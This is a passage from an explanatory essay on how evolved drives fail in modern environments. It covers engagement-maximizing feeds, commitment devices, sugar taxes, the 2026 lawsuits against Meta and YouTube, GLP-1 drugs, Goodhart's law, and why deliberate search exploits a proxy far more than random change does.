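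### How engagement can rise while welfare falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest who emptied it may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. In their model, a company wants its users to be happy but can observe only their behaviour.

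In the model, a user watches a series of videos and has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each video until it has had enough, and after each one there is a chance q that it is still interested. The same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. The impulsive self doesn't look ahead. After each video it moves on to the next with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". On average,

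videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the videos the reflective self wanted, and the second covers any watched after those. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, the reflective self wants ten videos on average. It gains one point from each of them and loses one point for every video after that.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit to the user |
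|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

In an A/B test, viewing would rise with every increase in p up to 0.9, although at that point the user loses nine-tenths of the benefit. Once p passes about 0.91, a visit does more harm than good. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so the user quits, and the company would see engagement collapse after a steady rise.

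Better videos also lengthen visits. With no impulsive viewing, raising q to 0.95 leads to a visit of 20 videos and a benefit of 20. Leaving q at 0.9 and making the videos as moreish as the user will tolerate also leads to a visit of 20 videos, but with no benefit. The company can't distinguish these cases by viewing time alone.

Moreish videos may also be more enjoyable. If v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, the user benefits most when p is about 0.68, watching 12 videos and getting a benefit of nearly 15. Viewing peaks at almost 30 videos when p is about 0.95, but the user then gets no benefit. Some pull is good for this user, but a company that maximizes viewing uses far more than is best for them.

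### Did people's values survive?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. Allcott and colleagues make a similar choice when they define a self-control problem as consuming more than one would have chosen in advance. Both choices fit a hopeful argument about modern products:

1. On reflection, people disown some of what they consume.
2. They would go on disowning it over time and if they knew more.
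3. What people would endorse in this lasting and informed way is what they value.
4. So the products have captured people's behaviour but left their values intact.

People may criticize their own habits because they think they should. Participants in the study by Allcott and colleagues most often said they did too much or too little of five things, which were exercising, saving for retirement, eating healthily, browsing social media and using a smartphone. People hear plenty of advice about all five. But embarrassment alone probably wouldn't make someone keep a binding limit for weeks. People with a stronger desire for limits also reported more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. The first step is well supported for these people, but it doesn't apply to the 42% who wanted no change. Twitter users, too, slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, although they disliked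 its political posts.

The evidence that people continue to disown a habit covers months rather than years. The effect of the limits shrank only slightly over 12 weeks, by which time participants had experienced using their phones less. The students' views depended more on the question. Among TikTok users, 60% chose to have everyone leave the app for four weeks, compared with 46% of Instagram users. But only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of Instagram users. Because a month's break differs from permanent abolition, it would be risky to infer a preference for one from a preference for the other.

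Over time, people may resolve the conflict by changing their ideals. *It's Easy Being Free* points out that someone whose desires conflict can revise the second-order desire, and that people readily change how they see themselves to escape such a conflict. A man who stops wishing he watched less television will tell a survey that he is content, whether he has learned to appreciate television or has just stopped resisting it.

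Class and fashion also affect what people disown. Someone can be ashamed of watching three hours of reality television and proud of watching three hours of opera without knowing how either affects them. Watson imagines a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. He may sincerely disown them all his life, but only because of that belief. The problem is milder among the religious students who felt more addicted to pornography than others who watched as much. Someone's wish to eat fewer sweets is better evidence of their values if it comes from knowing how sugar affects them than if it comes from thinking sweets are vulgar.

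Drives and values can't be fully separated either. Watson notes that people value eating partly because they enjoy it, and that they might not enjoy it if they never felt hungry. A person who knows the facts about crisps and happily eats them endorses a pleasure that depends on an evolved drive. The manufacturer isn't exploiting that person, even if it tuned the recipe.

### Would people choose a pleasant illusion?

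The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people value more than pleasant feelings. If they didn't, it would hardly matter to them whether a friend or a chatbot supplied those feelings. In his thought experiment, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and once inside you won't remember that it isn't real. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the scenario to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality.

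The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question, asking people to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. In one version, where life outside would be worse, only 3 of 24 chose reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard argues that status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are, may explain such answers, along with aversion to risk. However, the sample was tiny. Leaving the machine also meant losing the relationships people had inside it, which Weijers notes may have made the bias look larger than it is.

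To reduce the bias, Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine, and 55% chose the machine. In another experiment, 29% of people accepted the machine, but 53% accepted a pill that improved their feelings without changing what they perceived. People accept sweeteners but not substitutes for their children, and these results similarly suggest that many will accept artificial pleasure if they don't lose contact with the world.

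Status quo bias also makes it harder to interpret what people say about products. People may endorse a social media feed because they have had one since the age of 12, or reject it because they grew up without one. Researchers could partly separate familiarity from considered approval by asking the same people what they think of a product before they start using it, while they use it, and after several weeks without it.

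### Does reflection deserve special authority?

Natural selection shaped both people's drives and their capacity to reflect on them. People may want self-discipline partly because they want to be admired for it, and the desire for approval is itself a drive.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate the general worry with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it. Similarly, if selection favoured certain values because they helped people reproduce, whether or not they were correct, people may have no good grounds for holding them.

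This argument doesn't favour impulse over reflection if it is used against all values, because natural selection shaped impulses at least as directly as it shaped reflective values. Dale and Saad describe such sweeping versions as arguably the least plausible. A narrower version would have to show that a particular judgement, such as contempt for idle pleasure, has a more suspect origin than the rest.

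To say that someone overuses a product is to compare what they do with what they care about, whether or not their values are correct and however they came to hold them. Reflection helps with this comparison because a person looking back over a month can weigh lost sleep and neglected friends against the pleasure of watching videos, while the urge to watch another responds only to the next video.

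This advantage has limits, since people can also reflect badly. The Pomona notes raise the question of whether someone might be freer acting on a desire they wish they didn't have. A workaholic who despises her wish for a day off, for example, might be freer and better off taking it.

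## How do people and societies defend themselves?

People learn to ignore a type of advertisement within a few years, but a society can take decades to turn against a product, and genes take thousands of years to adapt. Sugar taxes and warning labels have modestly reduced the sugar people buy, often because companies changed their recipes. New medicines reduce appetite. In 2026, lawsuits led Meta to accept limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. Companies find ways around most of these defences, but the decline of smoking shows that slow defences can still work.

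### Learning to ignore advertisements

In October 1994, the online magazine HotWired ran some of the web's first banner advertisements. About 44% of the people who saw AT&T's banner reportedly clicked on it. Banners today typically get about one click per thousand views, or fewer. By 1998, researchers Jan Benway and David Lane had named the effect "banner blindness", after finding that people searching a website often missed a link because it was in a large, bright banner.

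Habituation probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The first banners had little competition, and early web users may have clicked out of curiosity. But the gull chicks also lost interest in a model they saw too often, and people can habituate to advertising without understanding who is behind it or why.

Habituation protects people less against products that deliver a reward. People can learn to ignore banner advertisements, which give them nothing, but chocolate supplies sugar every time, and the appetite for it returns by the next meal. Habituation is also specific to a particular form, so advertisers can get around it by changing the form. After banners they turned to pop-ups, which browsers began to block, and then to advertisements that look like ordinary posts in a feed.

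### Making commitments

People who can't ignore a temptation can restrict their own access to it. Allcott and colleagues tested phone limits that took effect the next day and cut use by 16%. The economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a stricter commitment with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers could put their own money into a bank account for six months and lost it if they then failed a urine test for nicotine.

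Only 11% of those offered an account opened one, but people who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than people who did not. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 ÷ 0.11).

An American trial led by the physician Scott Halpern found the same reluctance. About 90% of smokers assigned to a programme that paid them for quitting accepted it, compared with 14% of those who had to risk a deposit. The reward programme therefore helped more people quit overall, although the deposit seemed to work better for people willing to accept either.

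### Norms and religious rules

A social norm also affects people who would never sign up for a commitment. In 1830, Americans aged 15 and over drank an average of about 27 litres of pure alcohol a year, much of it as cheap whiskey. Members of the American Temperance Society, formed in 1826, preached against spirits and signed pledges to give them up. By 1840 average consumption had fallen to about 12 litres, and it is now about 9.5.

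These early figures are estimates, and an economic depression that began in 1837 may have contributed to the fall. Prohibition laws can't explain it, because Maine did not pass the first statewide ban until 1851.

Religious rules can keep consumption low for centuries. The World Health Organization estimated that in 2016, people aged 15 and over drank an average of 0.6 litres of pure alcohol in its Eastern Mediterranean region, where most countries are largely Muslim, and 9.8 litres in Europe. Several of the Muslim countries also ban or restrict alcohol by law, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of religion alone.

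Norms can also let a group of friends leave Instagram together and keep their social life, which personal commitments can't do. But norms can condemn harmless pleasures as easily as harmful ones, and they can make people ashamed of a habit without reducing it, as with the religious students who watched pornography.

### Taxes and warning labels on food

Laws on food have had measurable effects on what people buy.

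| Measure | Effect on purchases | How companies or shoppers adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, tax of 1 peso a litre on sugary drinks, 2014 | Taxed drinks 5.5% below the expected level in the first year, 9.7% in the second | Untaxed drinks, mainly bottled water, sold better |
| Philadelphia, tax of 1.5 cents an ounce on sweetened drinks, 2017 | Sales down 51% in the city, or 38% after counting extra sales nearby | Some people shopped outside the city |
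| United Kingdom, levy on sugary soft drinks, 2018 | Sugar bought in soft drinks down about 10% after a year, volume unchanged | Share of drinks above the levy's threshold fell from 49% to 15% |
| Chile, warning labels and limits on marketing to children, 2016 | Sugar in food and drink purchases down about 10%, calories down 3.5% | Share of products over the limits fell from 51% to 44% |

The British levy on sugary drinks worked mainly by making it more profitable for manufacturers to cut sugar from their recipes. They initially paid 24 pence a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence on those with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing below that. A company that cut its drink from 8.5 grams to 4.9 saved 48 pence in tax on a two-litre bottle. The government announced the levy two years in advance, and many companies changed their recipes before it took effect.

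The levy is easier to link to changes in sugar purchases than to changes in health. The epidemiologist Nina Rogers and colleagues found that obesity among English girls aged 10 and 11 was 8% lower than expected from earlier trends, but found no such change in boys of the same age. The government plans to lower the levy's sugar threshold to 4.5 grams in 2028 and to include milk-based drinks.

Chile puts a black octagon on packaged foods that exceed limits for sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. The calorie limit applies per 100 grams, so it targets energy density, which mattered most in Hall's feeding trials. The law also bans companies from marketing these foods to children or selling them in schools. The nutrition researcher Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues compared purchases with projections from earlier trends. People bought about 49 fewer calories a day from labelled products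 but more from other products, so the total fell by only about 16. Manufacturers also replaced some sugar with other sweeteners, which removes a label without making the product less sweet.

### Limits on food advertising

In the first year of Chile's law, preschool children saw 44% fewer television advertisements for the restricted foods, and adolescents saw 58% fewer. The United Kingdom went further in January 2026, when it banned television advertisements for "less healthy" foods before 9 p.m. and paid online advertisements for them at any hour. Companies can still advertise their brands, so a burger chain can show its logo as long as the advertisement doesn't show a restricted product.

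The British government expects the limits to remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets. That is up to about 1.5 calories a day for each of roughly 13 million children. The effect could be larger for children who see the most advertising, but the average is far smaller than the 500 extra calories a day that people ate in Hall's first trial.

Plaintiffs suing food companies have struggled to link illness to particular products. In August 2025, a federal judge in Philadelphia dismissed a young man's suit against eleven companies. He had developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease as a teenager but had not shown which of their products harmed him. That December, San Francisco sued ten manufacturers on behalf of the public, an approach that does not require tracing an individual's illness to a specific product.

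### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

American law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The Star's *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026) explains that the plaintiff in a Los Angeles case avoided this protection by suing over the platforms' design. The 20-year-old woman said compulsive social media use since childhood had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads new posts as fast as the user reaches them.

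In March 2026, the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta's share equals about 11 minutes of the company's revenue. The larger threat is the number of similar lawsuits, which Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) puts in the thousands.

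MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta and Google appealed in July. A second Los Angeles trial ended before a jury was seated. Meta settled during jury selection at the end of October, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled the following Monday.

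In a separate case brought by New Mexico, a jury found in March that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. In August, the judge ruled that the platforms were also a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community that a court can order the defendant to put right. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that $420 million of the $567 million ordered in this second phase will pay for treatment for young people.

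The judge called Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers, though researchers still disagree about this. He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. But PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that he set no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

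### The settlement with the states

The largest case opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, and settled eight days later. Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion over ten years, and the judge approved the deal the day the states announced it. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

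The settlement also sets rules for users under 18, some of which become stricter if Meta's competitors adopt them too.

| Rule | Now | If competitors adopt similar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long both rules last | Five years | Ten years |

Parents can lift both restrictions. The stricter daily limit would halve the time allowed to a teenager who uses only Instagram, but one who uses both apps could still spend two hours a day on them. Meta will also hide like counts from teenagers, mute most notifications during school hours and let teenagers choose a non-personalized feed. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes "mandatory pauses" after 15 minutes of continuous use, while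 Meta (2026) calls them prompts. A prompt that a teenager can dismiss with a tap would be much weaker than an enforced break.

A teenager who logs off at midnight under these rules misses less than one who sets her own limit, because the rules apply to teenagers in 48 states and her friends have to log off too.

Critics object that Meta's new rules limit how long teenagers use the feed but leave most of how it works unchanged. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, compares the daily limit to a two-hour ration of cigarettes. He says in PBS News' *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* that he wants Meta to deal with the recommendations, which leave teenagers wanting more when the time runs out.

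Meta warns that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." Some may move to Meta's own messaging features, which are exempt from the time limit and the night block. Social Media Today expects people to use Messenger and WhatsApp as much as ever. Moving from feeds to messaging could be an improvement, because a private conversation with a friend satisfies a social drive more directly than a ranked feed does.

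Meta's settlement payments to the states are unlikely to change its incentives much. About $12.7 billion is certain, and the company will pay the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar rules and make matching payments. The certain part averages $1.27 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). After the American tobacco settlement of 1998, cigarette companies raised their prices to cover the cost, and the higher prices discouraged smoking. Meta's settlement can't reduce use in that way because its apps are free.

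### Is a feed's design a form of speech?

Critics of the verdicts say that courts can't separate a platform's design from the speech it carries. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that nobody would be addicted to an Instagram that showed only videos of paint drying, even if it had the same infinite scroll and autoplay. He concludes that the harm comes from the content, for which the law holds whoever posted it responsible. He also fears that the verdicts will expose every search engine and small forum to lawsuits, because they too have to decide how to order content.

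The thought experiment shows that design has no effect without content people want, but it leaves open whether design adds to the effect of that content. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, moving hostile posts up or down in people's feeds changed how they felt about the other party. But this effect doesn't settle the legal question, because a newspaper's choice of front-page stories also affects its readers and is plainly protected speech.

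In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts under its own content standards as expression. The Court left open whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behavior. X describes its newer system much like this. The free-speech objection is strongest against rules on ranking and weakest against a night block or a ban on notifications during school, which apply regardless of what the posts contain.

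In 2025, a federal appeals court let most of a California law on addictive feeds stand but blocked the part requiring platforms to hide like counts from children. Meta now hides them anyway under its settlement. A company can agree to terms that a legislature might not be able to impose, but the agreement binds only that company.

### Australia and Europe

Australia restricts children's access to social media rather than its design. Since December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts, or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Messaging apps are exempt.

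European regulators have focused on platform design. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms. It suggested that TikTok turn off infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen breaks and change its recommender system. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a company as large as Meta, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, which is nearly as much as the guaranteed part of its American settlement and could be due all at once.

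### Drugs that change appetite

Unlike taxes and time limits, a new group of medicines weakens the drive itself. After a meal, the gut releases a hormone called GLP-1, which helps to control blood sugar and signals to the brain that food has arrived. The hormone breaks down within minutes. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, activates the same receptors but lasts about a week, so a weekly injection keeps them active. The drug acts on parts of the brain that control appetite, and it can also slow the emptying of the stomach.

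In a trial with 1,961 adults who were overweight or obese, people taking semaglutide lost an average of 14.9% of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% on a placebo. Both groups also received advice on diet and exercise. In another trial, people taking the highest dose of tirzepatide, which imitates two gut hormones instead of one, lost about 21%.

In a smaller experiment, the psychologist John Blundell and colleagues gave 30 people with obesity semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12, and after each period let them eat as much as they wanted. On the drug, people ate 24% fewer calories, reported fewer cravings and wanted fatty, calorie-dense food less. Semaglutide therefore seems to strengthen the fullness signals that come too late when people eat ultra-processed food.

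Semaglutide may also reduce the desire for alcohol. The psychologist Christian Hendershot and colleagues gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults with alcohol use disorder for nine weeks. People on semaglutide reported weaker cravings and drank less on the days they drank, though they did not drink on significantly fewer days. An earlier trial of exenatide, an older drug of the same type, found no overall reduction in heavy drinking among 127 patients. The evidence for alcohol is promising but much weaker than the evidence for weight loss.

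These medicines don't change appetite permanently. In a follow-up to the large semaglutide trial, people regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year of stopping. Nausea and other side effects are common, and many people can't afford the drugs. Still, 12% of American adults surveyed in late 2025 by KFF, a health policy organization, said they were taking one.

Food companies have begun to adapt to GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, which reduce appetite. In 2024, Nestlé launched a range of small, high-protein frozen meals for people taking them. These meals could help customers, but another company might look for foods that still tempt people despite the drugs.

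### Genetic change

Natural selection can also adapt a population to a product, but very slowly. Many people in East Asia carry gene variants that change how the body breaks down alcohol. One makes drinking unpleasant by causing flushing and nausea, and its carriers have a much lower risk of alcoholism. Another spread in southern China around the time people began to farm rice, up to 10,000 years ago. Some researchers think it spread because it protected people against heavy drinking, but other explanations are possible.

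A simple calculation shows why this takes so long. Suppose each copy of a protective variant leaves 1% more descendants than the alternative. The ratio of protective to other copies then grows by 1% each generation. For the variant to rise from 1% of copies to 50%, that ratio has to grow 99-fold, which takes

ln(99) ÷ ln(1.01) ≈ 462 generations

At 25 years a generation, that is about 11,500 years. Even with a 5% advantage it would take more than 2,300.

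### Slow defences against fast search

The other defences are much faster than this, but most are slow compared with the search they oppose.

| Defence | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment tool | A phone limit | One day |
| Habituation | Banner blindness | About four years from the first banners to its naming |
| Norm | American temperance | 14 years from the first national society to a halving of drinking |
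| Law | Meta's settlement | 17 years after Facebook added the like button |
| Drug | Semaglutide | Nearly 40 years from the discovery of GLP-1 to approval for weight loss |
| Genetic change | A variant with a 1% advantage | About 11,500 years |

A company could have run about 440 two-week A/B tests one after another in the 17 years between the like button and the settlement, and large companies run hundreds at once. But speed alone doesn't decide the outcome, because as long as a tax or ban is in force, a company has to keep finding profitable ways around it, and each may be less profitable than the one before.

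Smoking shows how this can happen. Cigarette-rolling machines spread in the 1880s, and American consumption rose from 54 cigarettes per adult a year in 1900 to 4,345 in 1963. In 1964, the US Surgeon General published a report linking smoking to lung cancer. Over the next decades, governments took cigarette advertisements off television, raised taxes and banned smoking in offices and restaurants. Evidence that smoke harms bystanders also led people to see smoking as an offence against others rather than a private habit. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023.

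Tobacco companies responded to nearly every anti-smoking measure, first with filters and "light" brands and later by investing in e-cigarettes. In 2019, 27.5% of American high-school students said they had vaped in the past month. After a public outcry and new restrictions, the figure fell to 7.8% by 2024. Smoking was in some ways easier to regulate than social media. Every cigarette burns tobacco, so a tax or a smoking ban still applied when a company changed the filter or the flavour, whereas a platform can replace a restricted feature with one that no rule mentions. Smoking still killed about 20 million Americans in the fifty years after the Surgeon General's report.

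## Do evolved drives fail because the world is new, or because someone exploits them?

Novelty alone explains some failures, such as short-sightedness and men's lack of interest in sperm banks. Others, such as those involving slot machines and ranked feeds, depend on someone who searches for what works and profits from it. Processed food involves both. In such cases, novelty usually creates the weak point, and someone then finds it and produces stimuli that act on it more strongly.

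### Telling the two apart

Four questions help to separate a novelty failure from an exploitation failure:

1. **Does anyone gain from the failure itself?** Opticians earn money from short-sightedness, but they do it by correcting the problem. A casino earns money from the gambler's losses.
2. **Did a search find the stimulus?** Moskowitz's 61 formulas for Dr Pepper were a search. Nobody designed cars to defeat hedgehogs.
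3. **Does the stimulus grow stronger under competition?** Snack companies copy whatever sells, but carmakers don't compete to run over more hedgehogs.
4. **Would the failure remain if the seller vanished?** The fair version of this test removes whoever profits but leaves the technology. People could still bake cakes with cheap sugar, but no company would send notifications to bring them back to a feed.

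No single answer settles whether a seller is exploiting customers, because sellers gain from nearly everything they sell, and competition also makes shoes more comfortable. The case for exploitation is strongest when all four answers support it and the customers object on reflection.

### Forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can fail once someone optimizes it. All four have examples among evolved drives.

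| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors | The sweetest fruit is not always the most nourishing |
| Extremal | The proxy reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds | A gull prefers a giant dummy egg |
| Causal | An action breaks the link between proxy and target | A sweetener supplies the taste without the calories |
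| Adversarial | Someone with different aims makes the proxy fail | A cuckoo chick begs like a whole brood |

Regressional errors are unavoidable but often mild. Suppose a fruit's sweetness equals its food value plus a random error, and the value and the error follow bell curves of the same width. Fruit that is 4 units sweeter than average will then be only 2 units more nourishing on average, so choosing sweet fruit still helps. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong. If very large errors are common enough, the highest proxy scores come mostly from errors, and choosing by score becomes useless or even harmful.

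According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the relationship between a signal and what it tracks can change sharply outside the familiar range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Fullness signals seem to fail similarly with dry, soft food.

The adversarial form overlaps with the others. As Manheim and Garrabrant explain, someone with different aims can push a proxy to an extreme, add to its ordinary errors or break its causal link to the target. Candy that is 81% sugar can therefore be both an extremal and an adversarial failure. The company selects for sweetness only because customers do.

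Exploitation failures correspond to the adversarial form, but *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) points out that agents can stumble into such failures as well as exploit them deliberately. Novelty failures fit less neatly, because Manheim and Garrabrant count only failures that optimization causes. This excludes the hedgehog on the road, but someone who always picks the sweetest food in a shop is optimizing a proxy, even without an exploiter.

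### How much more damage a search does

An undirected change rarely hits a proxy's weak point. Suppose a drive responds to 10,000 features of a product and adds up their effects, and raising any feature by 0.01 makes the drive overvalue the product by 0.01. If the world changes and every feature moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the errors mostly cancel. The total error is typically about

0.01 × √10,000 = 1

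If someone instead raises every feature by 0.01, the errors all add up:

0.01 × 10,000 = 100

The two changes are the same size, but the deliberate one does 100 times as much damage.

The same rule holds for any linear proxy, meaning one that adds up weighted features. With d features, a random change typically moves the error about 1/√d as much as the worst change of the same size. A random change of length 1 has components along d perpendicular axes, one of which can be the worst direction. The squares of these components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the component in the worst direction is typically about 1/√d.

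Researchers have studied this effect in image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved that random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest deliberate change to fool a linear classifier with d features. Their estimates were also accurate for deep neural networks, whose boundaries between labels are curved. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 features, in which random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the smallest deliberate change to fool a linear classifier. The factor is lower than √2,500 = 50 because the calculation allows only a 1% chance that the noise causes a mistake.

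A company can benefit from searching, and do damage, without controlling everything about a product. Fawzi and colleagues found that someone who can search only a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change about ten times as large as the smallest one that works. With 10,000 dimensions, purely random noise would have to be about 100 times as large as that smallest change.

Companies don't know the worst direction in advance, so they search for it by testing. In the example with 10,000 features, suppose a company tries 10 random changes, keeps the one that draws the strongest response and repeats this for 100 rounds. Each round adds about 1.54 to the error, for a total of 154. A hundred random changes without selection would typically add up to an error of about 10. Testing produces about 15 times as much error as undirected change, though the worst change of the same overall size would produce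 about 1,000. These figures only illustrate the advantage of search. They don't measure it for food or social media feeds, because real drives aren't linear and nobody has counted their features.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, linked failures caused by novelty to failures that can be exploited. They added random noise to pictures made up of 3,072 numbers, moving each picture a distance of about 5.54. If a linear classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy versions of a picture, it must also mislabel some version only 0.23 away from the original. The neural networks they tested followed much the same pattern. A system that occasionally fails on random changes therefore also fails on some much smaller change, which a search can find.

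By this reasoning, novelty and exploitation can act on the same defect in a drive, but the defect affects people far more often when someone is searching for it. A changed food supply might happen to include a few foods that overstimulate the appetite. A company that tests recipes can find those foods and sell them widely.

### Sorting the cases

The table applies the four tests to eight familiar cases.

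| Case | Who gains from the failure? | Found by search? | Stronger under competition? | Remains without the seller? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | Nobody | No | No | Yes | Novelty |
| Sedentary work | Nobody | No | No | Yes | Novelty |
| Ignoring sperm banks | Nobody | No | No | Yes | Novelty |
| Contraception | Makers and users | Yes | Yes, more reliable | Yes | Users' own choice |
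| Cigarettes | Tobacco companies | Partly | Yes | Partly | Mostly exploitation |
| Slot machines | Casinos and machine makers | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Exploitation |
| Ranked feeds | Platforms | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly exploitation |
| Processed food | Food companies | Partly | Yes | Partly | Mixed |

Short-sightedness shows that a new environment can cause harm without anyone exploiting it, although it is a failure of the eye rather than of a drive. A child's eyes adjust their growth to what they see, and children who spend little time outdoors are more likely to become short-sighted. Sedentary work is similar. Avoiding needless effort made sense when people had to walk and dig for their food. Employers now gain from the work people do at their desks, but not from the sitting itself.

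Sperm banks are the clearest case of an evolved drive failing because the world is new. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, mentions a Dutch donor who may have 1,000 biological children, and argues that no other reproductive strategy is nearly as effective. Yet most men ignore this opportunity, and nobody profits when they do.

Contraception appears to meet three of the tests for exploitation. Companies profit from separating sex from births, they searched for ways to do it, and competition rewards them for doing it more reliably. But users want that separation, so by their own values nothing has failed. The tests therefore work only if we judge failure by the customers' own values. Contraception also doesn't depend on a modern industry, since forms of the condom are at least 5,000 years old, as AI researcher Jacob Cannell notes in *Evolution Solved Alignment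 (what sharp left turn?)*.

Tobacco was addictive before anyone advertised it, so some people would smoke even without tobacco companies. Cheap machine-made cigarettes were new, but the companies then engineered them to deliver nicotine faster and marketed them heavily.

Slot machines are the case that depends most on a seller exploiting the drive. If a machine returns 92 cents of every dollar staked, a gambler who makes 600 one-dollar bets an hour will lose an average of $48 an hour. If friends play dice against each other for the same stakes, some will still lose too much, but the group will lose nothing. Slot machine gamblers lose money as a group only because someone designed the machine to keep part of what they stake.

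With social media feeds, it is less clear whether novelty or exploitation is to blame. A chronological feed would still offer gossip and approval, and Facebook appears to have harmed students before it began ranking posts. Ranking algorithms also search for whatever keeps each user responding.

Processed food is the most mixed case of novelty and exploitation. Its energy density is partly a by-product of making food last longer, while its flavour and texture result more from deliberate tuning. Without food companies, people could still make fatty, salty omelettes at home, but cooking them would take more effort than eating something ready-made.

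### The case for exploitation

Yudkowsky made the commercial argument in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), after several people had died playing online games for days without rest. Because people can't taste whether a food is healthy, a candy company has a strong incentive to improve the taste and a much weaker one to make the candy healthy. Competition then keeps making products more tempting. A company that stops at the point where players enjoy its game but keep the jobs that pay for it could, Yudkowsky suggests, lose half its customers to a rival whose game is 5% more addictive.

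That figure is plausible only if the games are close substitutes. Suppose two equally appealing games split the market, and players' relative preferences for them follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 7.5%, a 5% improvement raises one game's share from 50% to 75%, and the rival loses half its players. If the standard deviation is 50%, the rival loses only about 8% of its players. The pressure to be slightly more tempting should therefore be strongest among products that are hard to tell apart, such as similar snacks or feeds of short videos.

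Yudkowsky also argues that willpower is a limited supply of mental energy, which modern temptations drain faster than ancestral ones did. This claim now looks weaker, because in 2016 researchers in 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment on the depletion of self-control and found almost no effect. The commercial argument doesn't depend on it, since a seller can profit from temptation whether or not resisting it depletes willpower.

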